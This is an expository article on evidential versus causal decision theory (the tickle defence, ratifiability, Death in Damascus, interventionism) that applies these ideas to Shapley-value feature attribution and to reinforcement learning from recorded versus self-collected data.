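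A critic can object that the balance of allies and evil twins matters to the agent only if she has some idea which group is larger. If she thinks it equally likely that allies outnumber evil twins by a million and that evil twins outnumber allies by a million, the two possibilities cancel in her calculation, leaving the original 8.8, which was not enough. She has some reason to expect more allies, since people who reason alike may also tend to have similar values. The wager then depends on that guess about strangers' values, as well as on the case for hedging.

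## Whether self-knowledge makes the two values agree

Many evidentialists would chew the herb too. They think the evidential value of −37 is right for an observer who knows only that somebody chews, but that a woman deciding whether to chew knows more about herself. In the 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells developed this idea into a general defence of evidential decision theory. He argued that if an agent takes account of everything she knows about her own mind, her choice gives her no further evidence about things it can't affect.

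### The tickle defence

The gene in the herb example has to influence chewing somehow. Suppose that it does so only by producing a craving, which 7/8 of carriers feel and 1/8 of everyone else. Of the people with the craving, 90% chew, and of those without it, 10% do, whatever their genes. Carriers then chew with probability 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8 and other people with probability 0.2, as before, and chewing is still worth +5 to everybody. In a population of 8,000 the numbers are:

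| | Chew | Of whom fall ill | Do not chew | Of whom fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 3,600 | 1,620 (45%) | 400 | 180 (45%) |
| No craving | 400 | 60 (15%) | 3,600 | 540 (15%) |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 1,680 (42%) | 4,000 | 720 (18%) |

The bottom row gives the familiar risks of 42% and 18%. But among people who feel the craving, chewers and non-chewers fall ill at the same rate. Seven eighths of them are carriers, so their risk is 7/8 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.45 whether or not they chew. For a woman who feels the craving, the evidential values are therefore:

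Chewing: 0.45 × (−95) + 0.55 × 5 = −40

Not chewing: 0.45 × (−100) + 0.55 × 0 = −45

Her causal values are also −40 for chewing and −45 for abstaining, since she already knows about the craving and chewing doesn't change her risk. For someone without the craving, the evidential and causal values are both −10 for chewing and −15 for abstaining. The craving screens off the act from the illness, so once she knows she has the craving, choosing to chew gives her no further evidence that she will get ill.

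The name "tickle defence" comes from a thought experiment that Khan (2023) describes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. An agent facing Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in his little finger just in case the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Once he has noticed whether his finger tickles, his choice tells him nothing more about the box. Few people get such tickles, but Eells thought that every agent has a "metatickle", a full description of her own beliefs and desires. Call it T, and let C be the common cause and A the act. If C can influence the act only through her beliefs and desires, then

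P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

An agent who is certain of T can drop it from both sides of the equation, which leaves the act A and the common cause C independent. Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A), and her act is no evidence about C or about anything correlated with the act only through C. In Newcomb's problem, C is whatever the predictor detected, so Eells's evidentialist takes both boxes.

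### What the defence assumes

The argument works only if the agent's choice comes from her beliefs and desires, she knows what they are, and the common cause influences the act only through them.

David Lewis objected that some agents don't choose according to their beliefs and desires, or don't know what these are, and that a theory of rational choice should give them correct advice too. Most of the students in the cold-water experiment denied having tried to change their tolerance, which suggests that ignorance of one's own motives is common.

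The knowledge also has to be nearly complete. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that what she feels is the craving and not ordinary hunger. The probability that she has the craving is about 99% given that she chews and 50% given that she abstains. Her evidential values are about −39.6 for chewing and −30 for abstaining, so she should abstain according to evidential decision theory. On these figures, chewing has the higher evidential value only if she is at least about 98% sure that she has the craving, or at least about 98% sure that she doesn't.

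According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know what she believes and wants without knowing how these produce her choice. She may doubt, for example, that she maximises expected utility. Her choice can then give her evidence about how she decides, which the common cause may also have influenced.

Suppose the gene weakens people's resolve as well as giving them the craving. Half of the 400 people who crave the herb but abstain are now carriers, compared with seven-eighths of all people with the craving. Of these abstainers, 120 fall ill (30%), compared with 1,680 of the 3,600 chewers (47%). For a woman who knows she has the craving, the evidential values are about −42 for chewing and −30 for abstaining. The two theories still disagree, even though she knows her desires perfectly.

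Eells replied that the agent will think such an influence too slight to matter, because her training and general genetic make-up have far more effect on how rationally she decides. That is plausible for a gene that causes an illness, but less so for a predictor who studies how people decide. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* describes a predictor who bases the forecast on both the agent's inclination and whether she will follow it. Even if she knows her inclination, acting on it then gives her further evidence about the forecast.

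If T describes her mind so fully that it settles what she will do, one of her options has probability zero, and its evidential value is undefined under the standard formula. The herb example avoids this problem only because one person in ten acts against the craving.

### Statistics about other people

The 18% risk among the 4,000 people who don't chew the herb mostly reflects the 3,600 who don't crave it. A woman who craves the herb and abstains because she has read the statistics belongs with the other 400, who crave it but don't chew, and whose risk is 45%.

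This point is central to Huw Price's defence of evidential decision theory. Dohrn discusses it in *Egan and Agents*, using Price's example of Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Researchers have found that a bodily state that precedes migraine makes people eat chocolate, and that the chocolate does no harm. Suppose Coco is 90% likely to be in this state if he eats chocolate and 20% likely if he doesn't, the state always leads to migraine, and a migraine is worth −100 and the chocolate +1. The evidential values seem to be −89 for eating and −20 for abstaining.

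Price answers that the 20% figure describes people who abstain for various reasons, mainly because they don't want chocolate. Coco would abstain only to avoid the bad news. That motive explains his abstaining without reference to the state of his body, so it puts him in a special group for which he has no figures. Since a probability judgement should use all the available evidence, he can't apply the 20% figure to himself. Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate.

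Dohrn accepts part of this. If Coco eats the chocolate, he is probably in the state that precedes migraine, so the 90% figure still applies to him and only the figure for abstaining is unknown. Dohrn also warns that the argument goes too far if it implies that agents should discard every such correlation. Paul, who is deciding whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths, would then have to ignore that people who press it tend to be psychopaths. But Paul knows that he will survive if he doesn't press it, whatever his motive, and Dohrn thinks this justifies treating Paul's case differently from Coco's.

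Dohrn's remedy uses one made-up probability for both acts, by default the average of the two original figures. For Coco this is 55%, which gives eating a value of −54 and abstaining a value of −55. This produces the intended answer, but using the same probability for both acts makes the calculation the causal one, applied to an unusual estimate of Coco's risk.

Whether statistics about other people apply to someone who deliberates about the statistics depends on who those people were. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, say that people who gave up smoking only to lower their probability of having the harmful gene would have it just as often as smokers do. Researchers could in principle check this by following people who stopped smoking because of the earlier figures. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor's record can include people who knew the earlier record, thought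 about it at length and took one box because of it. If the predictor was right about 99% of them too, the agent cannot argue that the figure excludes people who deliberate about the record.

### Ratifiable decisions

Richard Jeffrey looked for a defence that didn't depend on identifying the common cause. Under his test, called ratifiability, the chosen act must still have the highest evidential value when calculated with the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it.

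The test requires a distinction between deciding and acting. An agent might decide to take one box and then, through some slip, take both. Suppose the forecast is 99% reliable about her decision, and a slip would be no evidence about the forecast. If she has decided on one box, taking it is worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 991,000, so the decision isn't ratifiable. If she has decided on both boxes, taking one is worth 10,000 and taking both is worth 11,000, so that decision is ratifiable.

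The herb example without the craving works the same way if the decision accounts for the whole correlation. If a person decides not to chew, her risk is 18% whether or not she follows through, so abstaining is worth −18 and chewing −13. If she decides to chew, her risk is 42%, so abstaining is worth −42 and chewing −37. Chewing has the higher value after either decision, so deciding to chew is the only ratifiable decision.

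Stern's predictor is a problem here too. If the forecast also depends on whether the agent carries out her decision, a slip would be evidence about what the box contains, and the decision to take one box may be ratifiable after all. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability doesn't make the two theories agree in every case. James Joyce has argued that the reasons for imposing the test depend on causal relations, so an evidentialist who adopts it no longer has a purely evidential theory.

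### Deliberation as a source of evidence

Eells answered Horwich with a version of the tickle defence in which the agent learns about herself as she deliberates. In a related model by Brian Skyrms, the agent starts with some probability that she will take both boxes. This probability rises while taking both has the higher expected utility and falls while taking one box does, and each change gives her new evidence about the forecast. According to Khan, an evidentialist who starts undecided finishes with a high probability of taking one box and some probability of taking both, so she doesn't end up agreeing with the causalist.

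Eells then added time pressure. An agent who must act soon can't stay undecided, and he thought this would lead an evidentialist to take both boxes. Simon Huttegger objects that being in a hurry is not part of what an agent believes or wants, so this departs far from evidential decision theory. Howard Sobel objected more broadly that Eells's dynamic defence fails in some problems where an act is evidence about the state of the world, and that even where it leads to the right act, it does so for the wrong reason. In the herb example, the defence recommends chewing because the agent has already learned the bad news from the craving, whereas a causalist recommends it because chewing does no harm.

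In 2023 Huttegger published a model meant to avoid these difficulties. As the agent learns more about her own beliefs and desires, the probability of the million given one act and its probability given the other move closer together, however likely she thinks each act is. Taking one box has the higher evidential value only while

P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes) > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

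The difference starts at 0.98. If deliberation brings it down to zero by any path, it must fall below 0.001 on the way, and from then on taking both boxes is better.

Huttegger allows that the difference may not shrink that far if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides, and a predictor with a 99% success rate may well know more.

### Death in Damascus

Gallow's case of the man whom Death awaits in Aleppo or Damascus is a variant of a problem that Gibbard and Harper introduced, and Khan tests Huttegger's model on another variant. A woman in Damascus can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be in the city where he has predicted she will go. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing costs 1:

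| City where Death waits | She stays | She flees |
|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0 | 9 |
| Aleppo | 10 | −1 |

If the prediction is 99% reliable, the evidential value of staying is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and that of fleeing is 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9. Evidential decision theory recommends staying, because she will probably die either way and staying spares her the journey.

Causal decision theory's recommendation is again unstable. If she thinks it p likely that Death will be in Aleppo, staying is worth 10p and fleeing 9 − 10p, so staying is better only when p is above 0.45. Leaning towards either city makes her expect Death there, so neither decision is ratifiable. The two options are equally good when she thinks she is about 45% likely to flee. Some causalists say she should stop deliberating at that point and, if she has a suitable random device, let it choose for her. In the version without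 a travel cost, the decision to toss a coin is ratifiable if Death can't predict how the coin will land.

Now apply Huttegger's model. Write x for the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and y for the probability that he is there given that she flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing 9 − 10y, so staying is better when

x + y > 0.9

The comparison here depends on the sum of x and y, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which deliberation is supposed to remove. Making x and y equal doesn't determine their sum. Suppose x starts at 0.01 and y at 0.99, and they move towards each other at the same speed. They meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. If y had started at 0.79, because Death is worse at foreseeing flight, they would meet at 0.4, and she would flee. She would also flee if x stayed at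 0.01 and y fell to 0.01.

Khan thinks equal movement is the more plausible assumption, because the agent has no reason to trust one probability over the other. Under this assumption, her starting probabilities determine what she does, and she reaches the causalist's balance point only if she starts there. Khan proves that the same pattern appears in a broad class of problems with similar payoffs, and concludes that the model doesn't reconcile the two theories.

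A defender of Huttegger could dispute the comparison. Once x equals y, the evidential and causal formulas use the same probabilities, so a causalist who had learned the same things about herself would make the same choice. Khan's causalist wavers because she still regards her act as evidence of where Death will be. But the model would still lack an account of the value at which x and y should become equal, and in Death in Damascus the agent can't choose without one.

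### Choice as an intervention

According to the defences so far, the agent's evidence removes the correlation between her act and what the act can't affect. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that the correlation disappears because of what a choice is. On their view, evidentialists and causalists can both choose by evidential value, and they disagree only about whether an act is an intervention. If deciding to chew is an intervention, as the coin toss was in the herb experiment, it is no evidence about the gene, so the evidential values become −25 and −30, equal to the causal values.

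Stern, who develops this approach, admits that an agent in Newcomb's problem has no reason to believe that she is intervening. An intervention would be uncorrelated with the predictor's forecast, but she knows that the predictor foresees choices like hers. Stern's interventionist answers that a choice is genuine only if no other factor in the model causes it, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. The agent should therefore choose as if her choice were genuine, however likely it is that it isn't.

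An evidentialist can fairly object that this assumes the causal answer. The dispute is about what to do when the forecast tracks the choice, and the interventionist tells the agent to disregard those possibilities. Stern makes a related criticism of Meek and Glymour, who treat interventions as hypothetical events with probability zero, so the agent isn't using an ordinary conditional probability. She asks what would be likely if she acted in a way she is certain she won't, which is much closer to the causal formula. In Hagmayer and Sloman's experiments, people did reason about choices as interventions, but that shows only that people find the assumption natural.

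Stern also finds two gaps in the argument that interventions give no evidence about what they don't affect. One arises when the agent is unsure of the underlying chances. Suppose a woman in New Orleans knows that rain there has no causal connection with bad air in Shanghai. She has consulted two forecasters and knows that one of them is right about both, but thinks each equally likely to be the one. The pessimist gives rain and bad air a chance of 80% each, and the optimist gives them 40% each, so her probability of bad air starts at 60%. If she then sees rain, her probability that the pessimist is right rises to two thirds, and her probability of bad air rises to about 67%. In the same way, an agent who is unsure how likely she was to make a certain choice may learn something about causally unconnected facts by making it.

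The other gap involves knowledge of the future. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if the cause is their mother's smoking than if it is a genetic condition. She would slightly dislike smoking, and smoking can't change the baby's genes. But given the oracle's prediction, starting to smoke would be evidence that the baby doesn't have the condition. This is the same effect as in the example of the college that admits students with at least one talent, and it occurs even if her choice is an intervention.

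Stern suggests closing the first gap by counting a choice as genuine only if the agent is certain how likely she was to make it. If both forecasters had given rain the same chance, seeing rain would not have supported one over the other. He considers closing both gaps with the stronger requirement that every option have the same chance. The oracle's news makes smoking more likely than abstaining, so under this requirement the pregnant woman has no genuine choice while she relies on that news.

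Requiring equal chances is demanding. Of the people with the craving, 90% chew the herb. If that figure reflects each person's own chance of chewing, none of them makes a genuine choice about it. Stern doesn't insist that the requirement is true. He says that if it is naive, that may be the start of an interventionist argument against causal recommendations.

### Causes from the agent's point of view

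All these proposals treat the causal facts as fixed and address whether evidential reasoning can be consistent with them. Price and Liu argue that causal beliefs themselves depend on the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. On their view, to regard A as a cause of B is, roughly, to regard doing A as a rational way to get B. This reverses the usual assumption that it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B.

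Price and Liu's main example comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. This goes on for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which makes the case a Newcomb problem. The envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, so saying nothing saves tuppence either way.

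A causalist who thinks it is irrational to say "Click!" has to explain why saying it doesn't count as preventing the bill. If her reason is that causes can't come after their effects, Price and Liu ask why a rule about the order of events should govern what it is rational to do. If her reason is that saying "Click!" is not a rational way to avoid bills, she has assumed what she needed to prove. Either way, they argue, she can't settle a disputed case by pointing to the causal facts.

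Price and Liu compare causation with chance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should normally be 50% confident of heads. But if a trustworthy crystal ball shows the coin landing tails, it would be foolish to accept an even bet on heads. Lewis described this as an exception to the rule that confidence should match known chances, while Ned Hall said that the chance itself is unusual, but they agreed about the bet. Price and Liu think that Newcomb's problem allows the same two descriptions. Either causal decision theory has an exception there, or taking one box counts as a cause of the million, and in both cases the agent should take one box.

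This doesn't make every correlation causal. In the imagined case, people who give up smoking to avoid the news that they have a harmful gene have the gene as often as smokers do, so quitting isn't a way of avoiding cancer, even from the agent's point of view. Price and Liu can therefore recommend smoking in that case and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. They distinguish the two cases by asking whether people who act to get the favorable sign end up better off, so the objections to the argument from success also apply to their proposal.

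A causalist can also explain the appeal of Dummett's example without changing her theory. After months of success, the man should give some probability to an unknown mechanism by which saying "Click!" keeps bills away. If he would otherwise have a 50% chance of getting a bill for 100 pence, a probability above 4% justifies the tuppence. Price and Liu would ask what the mechanism must involve beyond a correlation that persists when people act on it. Dummett thought relying on "Click!" would be no more superstitious than relying on any other causal law.

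## Dividing credit among correlated features

An insurer's program may predict a client's risk of illness from dozens of features, and a client with a high predicted risk may want to know how much each feature contributed. If the features are correlated, the answer depends on whether we treat a feature's value as something learned or as something set from outside. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree over the same choice, though here it affects how to divide credit, not how to act.

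### The Shapley value

The usual formula comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in the early 1950s to divide what a group of people earn together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrates it with an example in which two people each own a right glove and a third owns a left one. A pair sells for $1, and a single glove is worthless. The three enter a room in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises what the people in the room can earn.

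There are six possible orders. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless she comes first, so she earns the dollar in four of the six. Each owner of a right glove earns it in only one, when she comes first and he comes second. The average payments are 2/3 for her and 1/6 for each of the other two. Under pure competition, the right gloves would sell for nothing because there are more right gloves than left ones.

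For n players, write v(S) for the worth of a group S, meaning what its members can earn without the others. Then:

Share of player i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of (v(the players before i, and i) − v(the players before i))

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) lists four conditions that only this division meets. The shares add up to what the players earn together. Players who always contribute equally get equal shares. A player who never adds anything gets nothing. Each player's share in a combination of two games is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

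### Features as players

To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the players. With no feature known, the best estimate of the program's output is its average over the population. Each feature's value for the case is then revealed in turn, and the feature gets credit for the resulting change in the expected output. The credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

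The worth of a set of features is therefore the average prediction when only those features are known. But the program needs a value for every input, so one has to average over the missing ones, and there are two ways to do it. Write f for the program, X for a random case, and x for the values in the case being explained:

Observational worth of S = the average of f(X) given that the features in S have the values in x

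Interventional worth of S = the average of f(X) given do(the features in S have the values in x)

In the second line, someone sets the known values by hand, and the missing inputs vary as they do in the whole population. Many papers call the first version conditional and the second marginal.

A small program shows the difference. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and its prediction is x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are +1 or −1 with equal chance. The case to explain is (1, 1). Its prediction is 1, and the average prediction over the data is 0.

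| Known features | Observational worth | Interventional worth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x2 alone is known. Observing that x2 is 1 implies that x1 is also 1, so the expected prediction is 1. Setting x2 to 1 leaves x1 equally likely to be −1 or +1, so the average prediction stays at 0. In the observational version, whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, so each gets 1/2 on average over the two orders. In the interventional version, x1 gets a credit of 1 in both orders and x2 gets 0.

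The herb example works the same way. Suppose a program takes the gene and chewing as inputs, and has correctly learned to rely only on the gene. It predicts a risk of 0.5 for a carrier who chews the herb, which is 0.2 above average. The interventional version credits all of this to the gene. In the observational version, learning that somebody chews raises the expected prediction from 0.30 to 0.42, so chewing gets 0.12 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives chewing 0.06 and the gene 0.14.

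### The case for typing in the values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version, using an example almost identical to the one with x1 and x2. They think it plainly wrong to give credit to an input that the program ignores. They distinguish the features of a person or thing from the inputs of the program, which are normally copies of those features but could be set to anything. The inputs cause the output, and that is the only causal fact needed to explain the program, so it doesn't matter how the features influence one another outside the computer.

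The theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for computing these shares, defined worth observationally. Because that is hard to compute, the software used the interventional average as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, and Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to warn them that the interventional average was already the right quantity.

They also ran experiments with linear programs, taking each input's contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. The interventional shares came closer to this standard, both in simulated data and in recordings from smartphones. This is weak support, because the standard is equal to the interventional share for a linear program, and someone who favours the observational version would reject it.

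The main objection to the interventional version is that it relies on impossible combinations of inputs. The 0 in the table is an average that includes the program's output for x1 = −1 and x2 = +1, which never occurs. This is harmless if the program ignores x2. But when x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, the data can't distinguish that program from one that computes 11x1 − 10x2, since both give 1 for (1, 1) and −1 for (−1, −1). The second program's interventional shares are 11 and −10, though its observational shares are still 1/2 each. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland made this kind of objection with risk management in mind, where highly correlated features can get implausibly large shares.

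An engineer might still want the 11 and the −10. If the two inputs ever differed, say because a sensor broke, this program would output 21 for (1, −1), and no one could predict this from the observational shares.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. The interventional version suits people who want to know about a particular program, and the observational version suits people who want to know about the world the data came from.

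Their first test used records from LendingClub, a lending site. They trained a program to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by their shares, and then reset up to ten features to the average, starting with the highest share. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. It had to, because the program was linear in the log odds of default, and a feature's interventional share is exactly how much resetting it to the average changes those log odds. Still, a rejected applicant has good reason to ask which inputs count against them, though the test doesn't show that changing those features would make the applicant more likely to repay.

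In the second test, Chen and colleagues used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended only on 40 of them, chosen at random. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. If the model drops a gene that affects the response and keeps one correlated with it, the interventional version gives the dropped gene no credit, while the observational version gives it some of the kept gene's credit. Ranking genes by the observational version identified more of the 40.

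The observational ranking is a better list of genes to test in the laboratory than the interventional one, but it doesn't show which of two correlated genes affects the response. When Chen and colleagues switched to a model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, the interventional ranking did about as well. Fitting that model took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

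Credit for an unused feature can also be informative. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 people in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but its correlation with the inputs gave it observational credit. They suggest that observational credit could also reveal when a program has no access to a sensitive feature, such as race, but relies on stand-ins for it. The interventional credit for race would be zero even if the stand-ins matched it closely.

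The observational version also has a practical weakness, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes as high sensitivity to sparse data. If only one person in the records has a certain exact income, averaging the predictions for everyone with that income returns that person's own prediction, and income seems to explain all of it. Analysts therefore have to estimate what similar people would be like, and each feature's share of the credit depends on how they make that estimate.

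### Causal Shapley values

Changing one input to a program doesn't change the others, even if the same change in the world would affect them. If a clerk enters "July" in January, the temperature in the next box stays the same, although the temperature would rise if it really became July.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) apply the do-operator to features in the world. Suppose that a program predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature, x1, and ignores the season, x2. Season influences temperature, so setting x2 to 1 also sets x1 to 1, and x2 alone is worth 1. Each feature then gets 1/2. Now suppose that a program predicts hotel bookings from the season, x1, and ignores the temperature, x2. Temperature doesn't influence season, so setting x2 leaves x1 unchanged, and x1 gets 1 while x2 gets 0.

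| What links x1 and x2 | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 causes x2 | 1 | 0 |
| A common cause | 1 | 0 |

The causal version therefore matches the observational shares in the first row and the interventional shares in the other two. Heskes and colleagues object to the interventional version because it gives no credit to root causes, such as genetic markers, that act on a prediction only through other features, and to the observational version because it gives the same shares in all three rows.

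Bicycle rentals in Washington illustrate the first complaint. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and a program predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The first figure is low for October and the second is high for December. The interventional shares explain both days in almost the same way, by temperature. The causal shares also give credit to the season, so they explain the two days differently.

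Someone who accepts the causal graph could still ask why the season (x2) gets only half the credit when it causes x1. That half comes from the order in which x2 joins first, before anyone has set x1. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) likewise traces credit of this kind to cases where x1 has not been set. *Asymmetric Shapley values* counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects, which would give the season all the credit.

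Heskes and colleagues show that asymmetric shares have a drawback. Suppose a program outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature's share is 1/4. Placing the first feature before the second in the causal order changes the first's share to 0 and the second's to 1/2, even though the first has no influence on the second.

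The larger difficulty is that somebody has to supply the causal graph. The data are identical in all three rows of the table, so they can't show which row applies. Heskes and colleagues accept that a complete graph is hardly realistic. Their method needs only a rough order (in the bicycle case, the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather) and a judgement about whether any remaining correlations come from common causes or from mutual influence. A mistake in either changes the shares, and the program's output wouldn't reveal it.

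### Current practice

Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined all three versions without settling which to use. Researchers don't agree on which is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational version as having "become standard", but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation, default to the interventional one, which means many users have probably chosen a version without knowing it.

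Supporters of the observational version have built better tools for it. *shapr* (2025) presents one such software package and argues that a model's output for combinations of feature values absent from its training data has little practical relevance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the interventional version for debugging and the observational one for measuring how well a feature predicts the outcome, which is close to the view of Chen and colleagues.

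*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) asked analysts to judge the explanations. They gave the highest rating for clarity to a variant that draws every missing feature separately. This variant breaks even more correlations than the ordinary interventional version, so it produces more impossible cases. The rating suggests that people will like the variant, but it isn't a reason to trust it, because a clear explanation can still mislead. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) takes the more radical view that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining predictions except in narrow settings.

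### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

All three versions explain a program's prediction, and the features behind the prediction may not cause the outcome. Suppose the insurer's program has data on who chews the herb but not on genes. It predicts a risk of 0.42 for chewers, compared with an average of 0.30. Chewing is its only input, so all three versions attribute the whole 0.12 difference to chewing. Even the causal version does this, because taking up the herb would raise the prediction, although it would not raise the risk of illness.

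The do-Shapley value replaces the program's prediction with the real outcome, Y:

Worth of S = the average of Y given do(the features in S have the values in x)

Since chewing doesn't affect the illness, its share is zero. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) identifies this change of target as the key difference from causal Shapley values. Clients need the 0.12 if they want a lower premium and the zero if they want to stay well.

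A feature's evidential value can still differ from its causal value when a program has several inputs. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), X causes M, M causes Y, and a program predicts M from X and Y. Y has a causal Shapley share of 0.125 out of a total of 0.5, although changing Y would not affect M.

A feature can even get credit when it has no connection with the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a program that predicts diabetes from a measurement that depends partly on diabetes and a factor unrelated to diabetes that also affects the measurement. Once the measurement is known, a high level of the factor is evidence against diabetes, just as mathematical talent was evidence against sporting talent among the college's students. The factor therefore gets negative shares, as if it protected against the disease. The program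 does use the factor this way, and its predictions improve as a result, but raising the factor would not prevent diabetes.

Do-Shapley values avoid this mistake only if the analyst knows enough about the causes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known causal graph, data that can be used to work out the effect of setting every group of features, and some chance of every combination of values occurring. The example with x1 and x2 fails the last condition, because if the two are always equal, no record shows what happens when they differ.

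## Learning a feature's value from past outcomes

Suppose two computer programs learn the value of chewing the herb. A records program uses data on people who decided for themselves whether to chew it, and averages the results for chewers and non-chewers separately. It gets −37 for chewing and −18 for abstaining, which are the evidential values. An advice program advises a new client from the same population each day, recommending the herb or not based on a coin toss. If every client follows the advice, its averages approach −25 for chewing and −30 for abstaining, which are the causal values.

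The records program's misleading gap of 19 is twice its standard error after about 90 records, and further records only make the figure more precise. The advice program needs about 1,350 clients before its gap of 5 is twice its standard error.

A woman who experimented on herself would get different figures, because her genes are the same every day. Suppose the illness lasted a day and could recur. If she were a carrier, she would get −45 for chewing and −50 for abstaining. If not, she would get −5 and −10. Either way, she would correctly find that chewing is better by 5.

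### Own trials and other people's records

Both programs are simple cases of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow actions. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain when such a program can treat ordinary conditional probabilities as causal ones. Write a for an action, r for the reward, and x for what the learner observes besides the action. If x includes every direct cause of the action, and nothing that the action itself influences, then

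P(r | x and a) = P(r | x and do(a))

The arrows that an intervention removes affect the calculation only because the action is evidence about its causes, so they make no difference to a learner who already knows those causes. If the records listed everyone's genes, for example, the records program could compare carriers with carriers and would find the advantage of 5. The advice program doesn't need to know about genes, because its recommendations depend only on a coin flip.

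Schulte and Poupart's main example is a player in a game such as hockey. The player and the goalkeeper are each equally likely to be fit or injured, and the player is equally likely to be near the goal or far from it. The player shoots only when she is fit and near the goal, and she then scores if the goalkeeper is injured. If she shot while injured, she would never score.

A coach studies recordings that show where the player was but not whether she was fit. Half of the recorded shots go in. But if the coach orders a player near the goal to shoot, the chance of a goal is only 1/4, because half the time the player is injured. For a player who learns from her own shots and knows that she is fit, both calculations give 1/2.

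The coach's mistake also affects longer plans. Suppose he considers telling players near the goal to shoot half the time and pass otherwise, and the team keeps the ball near the goal after half of all passes. If s is the chance that a shot goes in, the chance V that the attack ends in a goal is

V = 1/2 × s + 1/2 × 1/2 × V

so V is two thirds of s. With the recorded rate of 1/2, the plan seems to produce a goal in one attack out of three. With the correct rate of 1/4, it produces one in six.

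The same problem arises if a driving program learns from drone recordings that show where the cars are but not their brake lights. Drivers brake when the brake lights of the car ahead come on, so the recordings leave out an important cause of braking.

Learning from other people's records is safer when the learner can see everything those people saw. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, which began by learning from masters' games of Go, a game with no hidden information. A learner still has to be careful about what it predicts from such games. Strong players may favour a certain opening and also win more often because of how they play later, so the opening could be a sign of winning without contributing to it.

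Schulte and Poupart argue that learners who collect their own data normally meet the condition, because they know what led them to act. Eells made a similar assumption about self-knowledge in the tickle defence. The assumption is easier to accept for a program that stores its inputs than for a person. In Price's example, Coco eats chocolate because of a hidden bodily state that precedes migraine. He could keep a diary for years and find that migraines follow 90% of the days when he eats chocolate and 20% of the others. He would have collected all the data himself, but without observing the state that makes him eat. If he let a coin decide whether he ate chocolate, the difference would disappear.

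Even learners who meet the condition can't answer every causal question from averages. For example, a fit player who shoots from near the goal and misses might ask whether a different shot at that moment would have gone in. Half of all such shots do, but the player can infer from the miss that the goalkeeper is fit, so a different shot would have missed too. Schulte and Poupart call this kind of question a hindsight query and show that answering it requires a causal model.

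### Repeating what has worked

*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers a learner who faces a series of problems like Newcomb's and always does what has brought the highest rewards in similar problems. Psychologists call this rule the law of effect. Oesterheld shows that it leads to evidential decision theory, because the long-run average reward after an act is the expected reward given that act, which is its evidential value. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the learner averages $990,000 after taking one box and $11,000 after taking both.

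Both this result and Schulte and Poupart's are correct for the advice program. The program's coin makes the evidential and causal values equal, so repeating what has worked leads it to recommend the herb.

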